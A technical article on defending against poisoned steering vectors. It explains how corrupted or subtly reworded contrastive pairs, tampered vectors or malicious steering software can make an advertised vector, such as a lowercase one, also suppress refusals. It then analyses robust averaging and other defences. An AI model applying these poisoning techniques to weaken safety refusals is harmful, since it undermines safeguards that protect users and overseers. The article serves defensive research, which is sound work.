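# Defences against poisoned steering vectors

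## How steering vectors are made and where they can be poisoned

A steering vector is a direction in a language model's activation space that a user adds to the model's internal state at runtime to change its behaviour. Steering needs no retraining, and the user can strengthen, weaken or turn off the effect by changing a single number. Researchers have used steering to make models more truthful or less sycophantic, and to control the language and format of their answers. They usually compute the vector from a set of example texts, and some users get the texts or the finished vector from strangers online.

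Poisoning means deliberately altering the texts used to make a steering vector, or the vector itself, so that steering has an effect the user did not intend. Most of the worry is that a vector will weaken refusals. For example, a user might install a vector to change the model's formatting, and the model would also start answering dangerous requests it would normally refuse.

### From example texts to a vector

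A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, called an activation, for each one. In a mid-sized model the list has around 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as an arrow in 4,096 dimensions. The model is a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer computes something from the current activations and adds the result back to them. The running total is called the residual stream. Since layers only add to this total, an outsider can add to it too, and later layers will process the addition as if an earlier layer had produced it.

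Now take a vector that somebody advertises as making a model write in lowercase. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, built one for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They started with 20 prompts. The positive version of each prompt ended with an instruction to answer in all lowercase letters, and the negative version was the same prompt without that instruction. Two such texts form a contrastive pair. They ran all 40 texts through the model, recorded the activation of the last token at layer 18, and subtracted the average over the negative texts from the average over the positive ones. This is the difference of means:

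$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^+ - \boldsymbol{\mu}^-, \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}^+ = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{h}_\ell(x_i^+), \qquad \boldsymbol{\mu}^- = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{h}_\ell(x_i^-)$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}^+$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}^-$ are the two averages, $N$ is the number of pairs, $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the positive and negative texts of pair $i$, and $\mathbf{h}_\ell(x)$ is the activation that text $x$ produces at layer $\ell$. Whatever the two texts of a pair share, such as their topic, mostly cancels in the subtraction. To steer, the user adds the vector to the activations at the same layer:

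$$\mathbf{h}_\ell \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_\ell + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength, which was 2 for the lowercase vector. If $\alpha$ is too low, nothing happens, and if it is too high, the model repeats itself or writes nonsense.

The number and format of the pairs vary a good deal. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, computed each vector from 800 pairs instead of 20, for behaviours such as power-seeking. Other groups use multiple-choice questions in which the two texts differ only in the final answer letter. Nearly all methods depend on pairs, though. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) lists four established steering methods that all need contrastive examples, and acknowledges that its own method has the same limitation.

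The formula already shows why tampering can work. Changing one positive text from $x$ to $\tilde{x}$ moves the vector by

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathbf{h}_\ell(\tilde{x}) - \mathbf{h}_\ell(x)\right),$$

so with 20 pairs a single text has one twentieth of its own shift to contribute. An attacker can get a large total shift either from a few texts that are very wrong or from many texts that are each slightly wrong in the same direction. The average preserves any difference that lines up across the pairs, including one that nobody put in the dataset's description.

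### The refusal direction

The same method produces the refusal direction, the one that matters most to an attacker. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, and took the difference between the two average activations. They repeated this across layers and token positions and kept the candidate that controlled refusal best. When they added the resulting vector, the models refused harmless requests: Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. When they erased the direction from the residual stream, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests. Subtracting the vector worked about as well, cutting the share of harmful requests that Llama-3 8B refused from 95%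 to 1%.

Their vector points from harmless towards harmful, so adding it produces more refusal. Poisoning research needs the reverse, the anti-refusal direction:

$$\mathbf{r} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{h}_\ell(p_j^{\text{harmless}}) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{h}_\ell(p_j^{\text{harmful}})$$

Adding $\mathbf{r}$ makes the model refuse less. Signs are hard to compare across papers because some groups measure against the refusal direction and others against its opposite. Aidakhmetov and colleagues switch notation between their main text and an appendix. With the anti-refusal direction as the fixed reference, a positive overlap always means that a vector pushes against refusal, whatever sign the original paper used.

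The standard measure of overlap is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{r}) = \frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert},$$

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. For scale, two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in size. The clean lowercase vector, meaning the one from the unaltered pairs, had a cosine similarity of 0.007 with the anti-refusal direction. For practical purposes that is a right angle. After poisoning, the figure was 0.48.

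In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that many steering vectors overlap with the refusal direction $\mathbf{r}$ even when nobody has tampered with them. Depending on the behaviour and the model, steering raised the success rate of jailbreak prompts by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. Overlap is therefore a safety problem, but it is not enough to show that someone poisoned the vector.

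It is also unclear how much of refusal one direction captures. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals over missing abilities. But steering along any of them gave much the same trade-off between refusing too little and refusing too much. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual safety, summarises two related results from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for recognising harm from the direction for refusing. The single direction is still used in practice. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts it by difference of means and checks it by adding it to some prompts and removing it from others. However,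 a defence that inspects only $\mathbf{r}$ would miss a vector that weakens refusal by some other route.

### Measuring the damage

A poisoned vector's attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the steered model answers instead of refusing. Its attribute compliance is the share of harmless prompts on which the model shows the advertised behaviour.

For the lowercase vector, Aidakhmetov and colleagues used 100 prompts of each kind. Three language models judged by majority vote whether each response to a harmful request was safe, and incoherent responses counted as safe. A simple text pattern checked for lowercase. The clean vector had an attack success rate of 0.04 and an attribute compliance of 0.83. At the same strength, the poisoned vector scored 0.55 and 0.91, so a user who tried both on harmless prompts would have preferred the poisoned one.

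A poisoned vector can also be harder to notice than a crude jailbreak. When Arditi and colleagues subtracted the full refusal direction, the models got measurably worse at predicting ordinary harmless text, which a careful user might notice. A vector rotated only part of the way towards $\mathbf{r}$ can keep its advertised effect and leave harmless output looking normal.

Attack success rates are hard to compare across papers because the prompts and judges differ. Li and colleagues, for instance, relied on a single judge model. It is safer to compare clean, poisoned and defended vectors within one study, at equal strength. Anderson and colleagues use neither measure in their main experiments. They score how strongly the model favours an answer that shows a behaviour over one that does not, so their results show whether steering still works and whether a second behaviour has appeared, but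 provide little direct evidence about refusals.

### Where an attacker can stand

Attacks that use steering against a model's safety training predate the work on corrupted pairs. In *Trojan Activation Attack*, Wang and Shu (2023) computed vectors from the difference between the activations of a safety-trained model and those of a counterpart without that training, then added them at inference. This cut Vicuna-7B's refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 82% to under 2%, and Llama-2-7B-Chat's from 76% to 48%. Their attacker controlled the whole vector and released a model with it already inside, so users never saw any pairs. They proposed checking that a deployed model contains no extra files and building in a mechanism that turns injected additions into meaningless output, but tested neither. Two studies in 2026 then examined poisoned data. Anderson and colleagues injected bad pairs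 and tried to remove their effect by averaging, and Aidakhmetov and colleagues hid a jailbreak in texts that still read naturally.

Those studies, together with work on steering software, leave an attacker four places to stand.

An attacker with write access to part of a dataset can replace or relabel a fraction of the pairs. Anderson and colleagues tried random text, pairs with the positive and negative labels swapped, and pairs for a different behaviour. If someone swapped the labels on 4 of the 20 lowercase pairs, those 4 would partly cancel the other 16 and mostly shorten the vector. Four pairs that contrast compliance with refusal would be more dangerous because they would change the vector's direction.

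An attacker who prepares the whole dataset can be subtler and alter a few words in most of the texts. Aidakhmetov and colleagues changed about 120 tokens across 40 texts, roughly 6% of the tokens open to change. Most replacements were near-synonyms, such as "message" for "letter", and the instruction that named the advertised behaviour stayed intact. No text had more than five changes, so at least 24 of the 40 must have been altered.

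The attacker can also supply a finished vector, along with its texts and a recommended strength. A cautious user would read the texts, recompute the vector from them, and try it on harmless prompts. The bundle in the same study can pass all three checks. The vector really does come from those texts, so recomputing it confirms only that it was calculated correctly. The attacker can also recommend a strength at which the jailbreak works well and the ordinary output still looks fine.

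Finally, the attacker can supply the software that applies the vector. This software can add something else even if every text and vector is clean. *Steering for Safety, Hijacking for Profit* (2026) audited eight steering frameworks and found none that verified a signature or a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the files it loaded. The compromised model that Wang and Shu imagined poses a similar problem, because its user receives the steering already built in.

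A defender can act at five points, from making the vector to using it. First, they can screen the texts. When averaging, they can use a robust mean estimator, which is meant to stay near the true mean when some data points are corrupt. Once the vector exists, they can measure its cosine similarity with the anti-refusal direction, or remove its component along that direction (orthogonalisation). Before deployment, they can test the steered behaviour on harmful prompts as well as harmless ones. Once the system is running, they can control files, permissions and what the software adds to the model.

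| What the attacker does | Where a defender can act | What offers little protection |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces or relabels a fraction of the pairs | Texts, averaging, finished vector, steered behaviour | Controls on the running software, which applies the bad vector correctly |
| Alters a few words in most of the texts | Finished vector, steered behaviour; texts, if the screen can catch edits that read naturally | Robust averaging, which needs most of the data to be clean |
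| Supplies a finished vector with texts and strength | Finished vector, steered behaviour; texts and averaging, if the user computes a new vector | Recomputing the vector only to confirm that it matches |
| Supplies the software | Running system; steered behaviour, if the test uses the deployed software | Any check on the texts or the vector alone |

Every row includes testing the steered behaviour because this defence does not depend on how the poison got in. However, it finds only what the tester thought to look for. Testing with harmful prompts will show if the model refuses less often, but it may miss a vector that makes the model slightly more power-seeking, which is closer to what Anderson and colleagues injected.

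### What makes an attacker adaptive

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the poison to pass it. An attacker can know the model without knowing the defence. In the main experiments of Aidakhmetov and colleagues, the attacker has full access to the model's weights, which is realistic for open-weight models, but does not design the poison to pass any check on the finished vector. If a defence stops this poison, that shows the defence works against an attacker who did not expect it.

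If the defender uses a language model to flag suspicious texts, an adaptive attacker runs a similar screen beforehand and replaces any texts it flags. If the defender instead rejects any vector whose cosine similarity with $\mathbf{r}$ exceeds 0.10, the attacker tries to make a vector that stays below this threshold and still weakens refusal. Whether such a vector exists must be tested experimentally, and the answer may differ between defences.

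Attackers may also know different amounts about a defence. An attacker may know only that some screen exists, may know its threshold, or may have the exact prompts from which the defender computed $\mathbf{r}$. Anderson and colleagues did not tune the corruptions they injected against any defence, and some of these corruptions, such as swapped labels or the output of a faulty text generator, could occur in a dataset by accident.

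## What the mathematics says about corrupted averages

A steering vector is the difference between two averages, so we can use simple algebra to predict the effect of many kinds of corruption on it. We can also work out which kinds a robust mean estimator could repair and how much clean data the estimator would need.

### Swapped and replaced pairs

Suppose someone swaps the labels on a randomly chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the pairs. The positive set now contains a share $\varepsilon$ of negative texts, and the negative set contains the same share of positive ones. On average over the random choice, the two means become

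$$\tilde{\boldsymbol{\mu}}^+ = (1-\varepsilon)\boldsymbol{\mu}^+ + \varepsilon\boldsymbol{\mu}^-, \qquad \tilde{\boldsymbol{\mu}}^- = (1-\varepsilon)\boldsymbol{\mu}^- + \varepsilon\boldsymbol{\mu}^+,$$

and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}} = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{v}.$$

Swapping fewer than half of the pairs shortens the steering vector but keeps its direction. Swapping 20% leaves 0.6 of the original length, and swapping 40% leaves 0.2. At 50% the vector is zero, and above that it points in the opposite direction. Below 50%, a user can repair the damage by raising the steering strength. For example, if someone swapped 4 of the 20 pairs used to compute the lowercase vector, raising the strength from 2 to about 3.3 would restore the original push.

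The formula describes an average over many random swaps. Real pairs differ from one another, so any particular swap also leaves a residue that points in a different direction. With 800 pairs this residue should be small, but with 20 pairs it could matter, especially once the vector has lost most of its length. An attacker can also choose which pairs to swap. In some pairs the negative text may be the more compliant one, and swapping only those pairs would tilt the vector towards compliance.

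Replacing pairs is more dangerous. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be the clean vector for a second behaviour, and let pairs for that behaviour replace a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the originals. Each average becomes a mixture of old and new texts in the same proportions, so the difference is a mixture too:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{v}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbf{v} + \varepsilon\,\mathbf{u}.$$

Random text is a special case. Gibberish on the positive side has about the same average as gibberish on the negative side, so $\mathbf{u}$ is close to zero and the vector only shrinks, to $(1-\varepsilon)\mathbf{v}$. If $\mathbf{u}$ is a real behaviour, the direction changes as well. When $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ both have length 1 and their cosine similarity is $c$,

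$$\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{v}}\rVert = \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)c},$$

$$\cos(\tilde{\mathbf{v}},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)+\varepsilon c}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}, \qquad \cos(\tilde{\mathbf{v}},\mathbf{u}) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)c+\varepsilon}{\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{v}}\rVert}.$$

Anderson and colleagues provide realistic values for $c$. Their vector for coordinating with other AI systems had a cosine similarity of −0.67 with the vector for incorrigibility (resisting changes to one's goals) and 0.80 with the vector for power-seeking. Putting these values into the formulas with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ gives the first and last rows below. The middle row is for two unrelated behaviours.

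| Cosine between $\mathbf{v}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ | Length of the result | Its cosine with $\mathbf{v}$ | Its cosine with $\mathbf{u}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.67 | 0.55 | 0.91 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.90 |

In the first row, the vector loses almost half its length. At the usual strength, the advertised behaviour would be weaker, and a user might wonder why. The corrupted vector still points away from incorrigibility, and would until about 40% of the pairs were replaced. Until then, the corruption mainly removes restraint that the clean vector would have supplied.

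The related behaviour is harder to notice. A vector with length 0.96 and a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original will pass nearly any test of the advertised behaviour. A user may see some power-seeking in the output, but the clean vector would have produced some too, because the two behaviours already overlapped. The component along $\mathbf{u}$ also changes less, rising from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with a rise from −0.67 to −0.17 in the first row.

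The middle row is the closest to a jailbreak, because the clean lowercase vector was almost perpendicular to the anti-refusal direction. If 6 of its 20 pairs contrasted compliance with refusal instead, its cosine similarity with that direction would rise to about 0.39, assuming vectors of equal length. Real vectors differ in length, and an attacker can exploit this. If $\mathbf{u}$ is three times as long as $\mathbf{v}$, replacing 10% of the pairs gives a cosine similarity of 0.32.

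### What a robust average can guarantee

If a defender could recover the two clean averages from corrupted data, the rest of the steering method could stay as it is. Statisticians have studied this problem since the 1960s, and they begin by specifying what the attacker can do. In Peter Huber's contamination model, each data point comes from the clean distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from an arbitrary distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) allows a stronger attacker, who inspects all $n$ clean points and replaces $\varepsilon n$ of them with arbitrary vectors. In both models $\varepsilon$ has to stay below one half, because otherwise the corrupt points could form a majority that looks just like a clean dataset with a different mean.

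Discarding points that look odd is an unreliable defence in high dimensions. If clean data follow a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions with variance 1 in each, a typical point lies about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$ from the mean. An attacker can put 10% of the points in a tight cluster that is also 64 away. None of them is unusually far out, but together they shift the average by 0.1 × 64 = 6.4. For decades, methods that ran in reasonable time had errors of this kind, which grew with the number of dimensions.

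Algorithms published since 2016 avoid that growth. If the clean data have variance at most 1 in every direction, the algorithm of Dong and colleagues returns an estimate $\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}$ that, with probability at least 0.99, satisfies

$$\lVert\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\rVert \le O(\sqrt{\varepsilon}) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\sqrt{d/n}\right),$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions, $O$ hides a constant factor and $\tilde{O}$ hides logarithmic factors as well. The first term is the cost of the corruption. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is about 0.32 before the constant, compared with the 6.4 above. It improves to $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, or about 0.15, if the clean data have variance exactly 1 in every direction and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. A steering vector needs two averages, so its error is at most the sum of the two.

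The second term is the problem for steering. With 4,096 dimensions, $\sqrt{d/n}$ is 2.3 for 800 texts on each side and 14 for 20 texts. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 410,000 texts per side. Even a clean sample has this error, because the average of a small sample differs from the true mean. Robust averaging may still work with few pairs, since the defender only needs to recover the clean vector, which steers well despite its sampling error. However, the algorithms identify corrupt data by comparing the data's spread with what a large clean sample would show, and that comparison can be wrong when the sample is small.

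*Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (Anderson and Phillips, 2025) examined this setting and describes two practical difficulties that also apply to steering. Both researchers also worked on the steering study by Anderson and colleagues. First, many of the estimators need the user to supply an upper bound $\tau$ on the corrupt fraction. If $\tau$ is too low, the error can in theory be arbitrarily large, and if it is too high, some methods discard good data. The better methods were not very sensitive to $\tau$ as long as it was high enough, but most of the experiments used the true fraction, which a defender would not know.

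Second, clean data may form several clusters. For example, prompts about cooking and prompts about tax law could easily produce separate clusters of activations. When Anderson and Phillips simulated clean data with three clusters, several estimators got much worse as corruption increased, possibly because they discarded a whole clean cluster as outliers.

### How the estimators work

Anderson and colleagues tried four kinds of robust estimator on steering data and found one, the Lee-Valiant estimator, the most consistently helpful. Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, designed it for honest samples that happen to include some extreme values. It has three steps:

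1. Set aside a fraction $\gamma$ of the samples and compute a rough centre $\boldsymbol{\kappa}$ from them.
2. Measure how far every sample lies from $\boldsymbol{\kappa}$, and drop the $t$ farthest.
3. Add up the offsets of the remaining samples from $\boldsymbol{\kappa}$, leaving out those used for the centre, and return

$$\hat{\boldsymbol{\mu}} = \boldsymbol{\kappa} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}(\mathbf{x}_i - \boldsymbol{\kappa}).$$

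The sum is divided by the full $n$, so a dropped sample counts as if it sat exactly at the rough centre.

The accompanying theorem guarantees nearly the smallest possible error, but only for independent samples from one distribution, with no attacker. Its constants are so large that even at the most lenient settings it requires about 28 billion samples and an "effective dimension" (total variance divided by the variance in the widest direction) of more than 100 million. Effective dimension can never exceed the actual number of dimensions, so the theorem cannot apply to activations with 4,096 entries. Lee and Valiant did not try to optimise these constants, and a sharper analysis might lower them a great deal. *All-Purpose Mean Estimation over R* addresses outliers, but for a separate Lee-Valiant estimator that works on single numbers.

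So if this estimator protects a steering vector, it is because dropping distant points happens to help, and no existing theorem covers that use. Anderson and Phillips's practical version uses half the data to find the rough centre and drops as many points as the user suspects are corrupt. With 800 positive texts and a suspected 10% corrupt, it uses 400 texts to set the centre, drops the 80 farthest, and keeps at least 320 for the final average. Anderson and Phillips average these directly, without counting the dropped points. Anderson and colleagues describe the method a little differently, saying that it starts from the ordinary mean and gives distant points less weight.

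All these versions rely on a point's distance from the centre. They work well against texts whose activations are far from the rest, but they would not remove the tight cluster in the earlier example because it is no farther out than the clean data. They may also fail to remove pairs for a closely related behaviour, and may drop clean texts instead.

Median of means, which also supplies the rough centre above, splits the data into blocks, averages each block, and takes the median of the block averages separately for each coordinate. Anderson and Phillips use 10 blocks by default. With 20 texts, each block holds two, so four wildly wrong texts can spoil at most four blocks, and the median stays near the other six. With 800 texts, each block holds 80. If 10% of the texts are corrupt and well mixed in, a given block has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of containing no corrupt texts. Nearly every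 block average then shifts in the same direction, and the median shifts with them.

Surprisingly, median of means did almost as well as the best methods in some of Anderson and Phillips's simulations with 10% corruption. This may be because the corrupt points were next to each other in the data, so they fell into only one or two blocks. A defender can't rely on this, because an attacker can scatter the bad texts through the file.

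Dong and colleagues' quantum entropy scoring looks for corrupt points as a group. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the points sits a distance $s$ from the rest along one direction. These points move the mean by $\varepsilon s$ and add $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)s^2$ to the variance along that direction. For the tight cluster, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $s = 64$, the extra variance is about 369, while clean data have a variance of 1. The attacker cannot move the mean far without also adding a lot of variance.

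The algorithm computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the data vary in every direction. If the largest variance exceeds a threshold, it gives each point a score,

$$q_i = (\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}})^\top U\,(\mathbf{x}_i-\bar{\mathbf{x}}), \qquad U = \frac{\exp(\beta\Sigma)}{\operatorname{tr}\exp(\beta\Sigma)},$$

where $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the current average. The matrix $U$ puts the most weight on directions with suspiciously high variance. With $\beta = 0$ all directions count equally and the score is just squared distance. With a very large $\beta$ only the single widest direction counts. Values in between can catch several groups of outliers that point different ways. The algorithm removes the points with the highest scores and repeats until the largest variance falls below the threshold. (The "quantum" in the name refers to a formula for entropy borrowed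 from physics, and the method runs on an ordinary computer.)

The usual variance threshold fails when the sample is small relative to the number of dimensions. With $n = 800$ points in $d = 4{,}096$ dimensions, clean normally distributed data will have a variance of about $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2 \approx 10.6$ in some direction by chance. The usual threshold for 10% corruption is about 1.7, so the algorithm keeps deleting points as outliers until almost none are left. In a simulation with 500 points in 500 dimensions, Anderson and Phillips measured an error of 20.8 with this threshold, compared with 2.5 for the plain average. When they included $\sqrt{d/n}$ in the threshold, the error fell to 1.04.

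With the correction, the threshold for 800 texts would be about 13, so corruption that adds only a few units of variance can go undetected. With 20 texts, the data have about 205 dimensions per point, but the simplified formula behind the new threshold holds only up to 16 dimensions per point.

Coordinate-wise pruning is simpler. For each of the 4,096 coordinates, it sorts the texts by their value, drops the lowest and highest fraction $\tau$, and averages the rest. With 800 texts and $\tau = 0.1$, it averages 640 values in every coordinate, and the dropped texts can differ from one coordinate to the next. This removes extreme values but does not detect a shift spread thinly over all coordinates. If each corrupt text is off by one standard deviation in every coordinate, most of its individual values look ordinary, but the text as a whole is 64 away from where it should be. If a tenth of the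 texts were corrupted this way, they would move the plain average by the same 6.4 as before, and pruning would remove only part of that shift.

The user also has to decide whether to run the estimator separately on the positive and negative activations or on the differences within each pair. This choice doesn't affect an ordinary average, but it does affect a robust one, because a text can look normal among the other positive texts while its difference from its partner is unusual.

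### How far small edits can move the vector

All the contamination models above let the attacker change a few points in any way. Aidakhmetov and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which the attacker may alter every text but only slightly, and prove a limit on how far the steering vector can then move.

The proof starts from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model. Suppose the attacker may replace at most $m$ tokens in each text, and every replacement has an embedding within distance $\rho$ of the original's. The embeddings of one text then change by at most $m\rho$ in total. Suppose also that the layers up to the steering layer amplify any such change by a factor of at most $L$. The activation of that text then moves by at most $Lm\rho$. An average cannot move farther than the text that moves most, so the positive and the negative average each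 move by at most $Lm\rho$, and in the worst case they move in opposite directions:

$$\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{v}}-\mathbf{v}\rVert \le 2Lm\rho.$$

The number of pairs does not appear in the bound, so if an attacker can edit every text, a dataset of 8,000 pairs has no better guarantee than one of 20. Collecting more pairs helps only if the attacker cannot edit the new ones.

The bound is hard to use in practice because Aidakhmetov and colleagues do not measure $L$. $L$ has to cover the most sensitive word in any text the attacker could produce, and some small changes may have large effects in a deep network. $L$ could therefore be so large that the bound rules out nothing of interest.

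Even if $L$ were known, the bound would limit how far the vector can shift but not the direction of the shift. A shift of about 0.47 times the clean vector's length, in the most effective direction, is enough to turn the lowercase vector as far towards the anti-refusal direction as the poison did. A shift of the same size in another direction might be harmless, changing only how often the model uses commas. To reassure a user, the bound would have to be well below half the vector's length, and someone would still need to test how much harm a smaller shift can do.

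### When most of the texts have changed

The guarantees for robust estimators hold only when fewer than half of the points are altered, and the word-substitution attack breaks this condition. It altered at least 24 of the 40 lowercase texts. With 20 texts on each side, at least one side must have had 12 or more altered texts, or 60%. The guarantees therefore don't cover that side's average, however many samples the defender has and however well behaved the clean data are.

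An extreme case shows why a better algorithm would not help. Suppose small edits move the activation of every positive text by the same vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The steering vector becomes $\mathbf{v}+\boldsymbol{\delta}$, but the distances between the positive texts, their variance in every direction and their order in every coordinate stay the same. The Lee-Valiant estimator therefore drops the same texts as before, and quantum entropy scoring assigns the same scores. Both return their old answer plus $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, as do median of means and coordinate-wise pruning.

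No method that uses only these positive activations can do better, because an unpoisoned dataset with true mean $\boldsymbol{\mu}^+ + \boldsymbol{\delta}$ would look identical. Running the estimator on the differences within pairs does not help either, because every difference also shifts by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$.

Real edits are less uniform. They shift some texts' activations farther than others and may not shift a few at all, and an estimator could catch some of this unevenness. But the shift that most texts share remains after averaging and changes the steering vector, and a robust estimator cannot distinguish it from the behaviour the dataset was meant to capture. To find it, a defender needs information outside the activations, such as the wording of the texts or the anti-refusal direction.

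## Experiments that inject corrupted pairs and average them robustly

A robust average has the best chance of working when an attacker controls only a minority of the pairs. Anderson and colleagues tested this case in March 2026 by corrupting up to 40% of the pairs in several steering datasets and measuring how the steered models behaved. Corrupting 10–20% of the pairs usually made little difference. With more corruption, a second, injected behaviour could appear while the advertised one still worked. Robust averaging with the Lee-Valiant method usually undid most of the damage, but it was unreliable when the injected behaviour closely resembled the advertised one.

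### How the experiments worked

Anderson and colleagues used three open-weight chat models: Llama-3.2-3B from Meta, Mistral-7B from Mistral AI, and OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. The datasets, which Anthropic had published to test language models for worrying tendencies, covered six behaviours: coordinating with other AI systems, preferring immediate rewards to later ones, seeking power, seeking wealth, wanting to survive, and incorrigibility. The last dataset originally measured corrigibility, but they reversed it because the models were already so corrigible that steering them further in that direction had little effect.

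The experiments used 1,000 contrastive pairs for each behaviour, 800 to compute the steering vector and 200 to test it. Each experiment was run three times, with a new random choice of pairs to corrupt each time. Three runs give only a rough idea of the variation, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

To score a vector, they gave the steered model the 200 test questions, each with two possible answers. A model assigns every possible next token a logit, a number that is higher for more likely tokens. The score was the logit of the answer that showed the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer, averaged over the questions.

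The experiments compared three vectors at each level of corruption. The first was the ordinary difference of means over all the pairs, including the corrupted ones. The second used Lee-Valiant averages over the same pairs. The third was the difference of means over only the uncorrupted pairs, which a real defender could not compute because it requires knowing which pairs are corrupted. With no corruption, the Lee-Valiant vector steered almost exactly as well as the ordinary one, so a defender would lose little by using it routinely.

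For each model and behaviour, the researchers tried steering strengths from −2 to 2 on the clean vector and chose the largest one before the score stopped rising steadily. They used that same strength for every corrupted vector. A vector that corruption had only made shorter would therefore score badly, even though a user could fix it by increasing the strength.

Before corrupting any text, they ran a simpler test to see how far a vector can turn before it stops working. They added artificial activations, making up 30% of the data, in a cluster far enough away to rotate the vector by a chosen angle. Steering got weaker as the angle grew, but the results varied widely between runs, and in some cases a rotated vector steered better on average than the original. They concluded that steering works within a cone of directions around the clean vector. A defender's estimator therefore doesn't have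 to recover the clean vector exactly, but an attacker can also tilt the vector towards something else within that cone without spoiling the advertised effect.

### Random text

Anderson and colleagues imitated a faulty text generator in their mildest corruption, replacing some of the pairs with random characters of the same length as the real texts. For most behaviours, even 40% random text had little effect on steering.

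The corruption barely changed the vector's cosine similarity with the clean vector, but it shrank the projected norm, which is the length of the vector's component along the clean vector. This agrees with the algebra, which predicts that 40% random text leaves 0.6 of the original length.

At up to 30% corruption, the Lee-Valiant vector steered as well as the vector from the clean pairs alone. Its length stayed close to the clean vector's until corruption reached 40%. Random characters would be easy for a human reader to spot, and they probably produce activations far from those of real sentences, which would also make them easy to handle for a method that discounts distant points.

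### Swapped labels

Swapping the positive and negative texts did more damage than random text did. Most behaviours became noticeably harder to steer once more than 20% of the pairs were swapped. The vector's direction changed even less, but it lost much more of its length.

The algebra explains much of the difference, because 20% swapped labels shorten the vector as much as 40% random text. If steering depends on the vector's length, it should survive random text over the whole tested range and start to fail at around 20% swapped labels, which roughly matches the results.

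The Lee-Valiant estimator brought the scores close to those of the clean vector, except at 40% corruption. It did so by restoring the vector's length, while the direction remained about the same as that of the corrupted average.

A short calculation suggests why it stopped working at 40%. Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the texts in the positive set are really negative, and both kinds of text are equally spread out around their own averages. The centre of the mixture then lies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from the positive average to the negative one. Compared with a genuine text, the expected squared distance of a mislabelled text from this centre is larger by

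$$(1-\varepsilon)^2\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 - \varepsilon^2\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2 = (1-2\varepsilon)\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert^2.$$

The estimator depends on this gap to tell the two kinds apart. The gap is 0.8 times the squared length of the clean vector at 10% corruption, but only 0.2 times at 40%. Ordinary variation between texts can easily hide a gap that small.

As Anderson and colleagues point out, tuning the steering strength would undo most of the damage from either of these corruptions, even without a robust estimator. The user would need some reliable test questions to tune it on.

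### Pairs for another behaviour

For the third kind of corruption, Anderson and colleagues replaced some of the pairs with genuine pairs for one of the other five behaviours. They tried all 30 combinations of target and injected behaviour on each model. This corruption changes the vector's length and also turns it towards the injected behaviour.

The results depended on how the two behaviours' clean vectors were related. The incorrigibility vector pointed roughly opposite to both the coordination vector (cosine similarity −0.67) and the power-seeking vector (−0.57). The second figure is surprising because resisting correction and seeking power seem likely to go together. A defender has to measure how two vectors relate, because the names of the datasets don't reveal it.

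When the behaviours were opposed, the corruption usually weakened the advertised behaviour and strengthened the injected one, as an attacker would want. Lee-Valiant averaging brought both scores close to those of the clean vector. It only partly restored the vector's direction and length, but the remaining error was presumably small enough to keep the vector within the cone where steering works.

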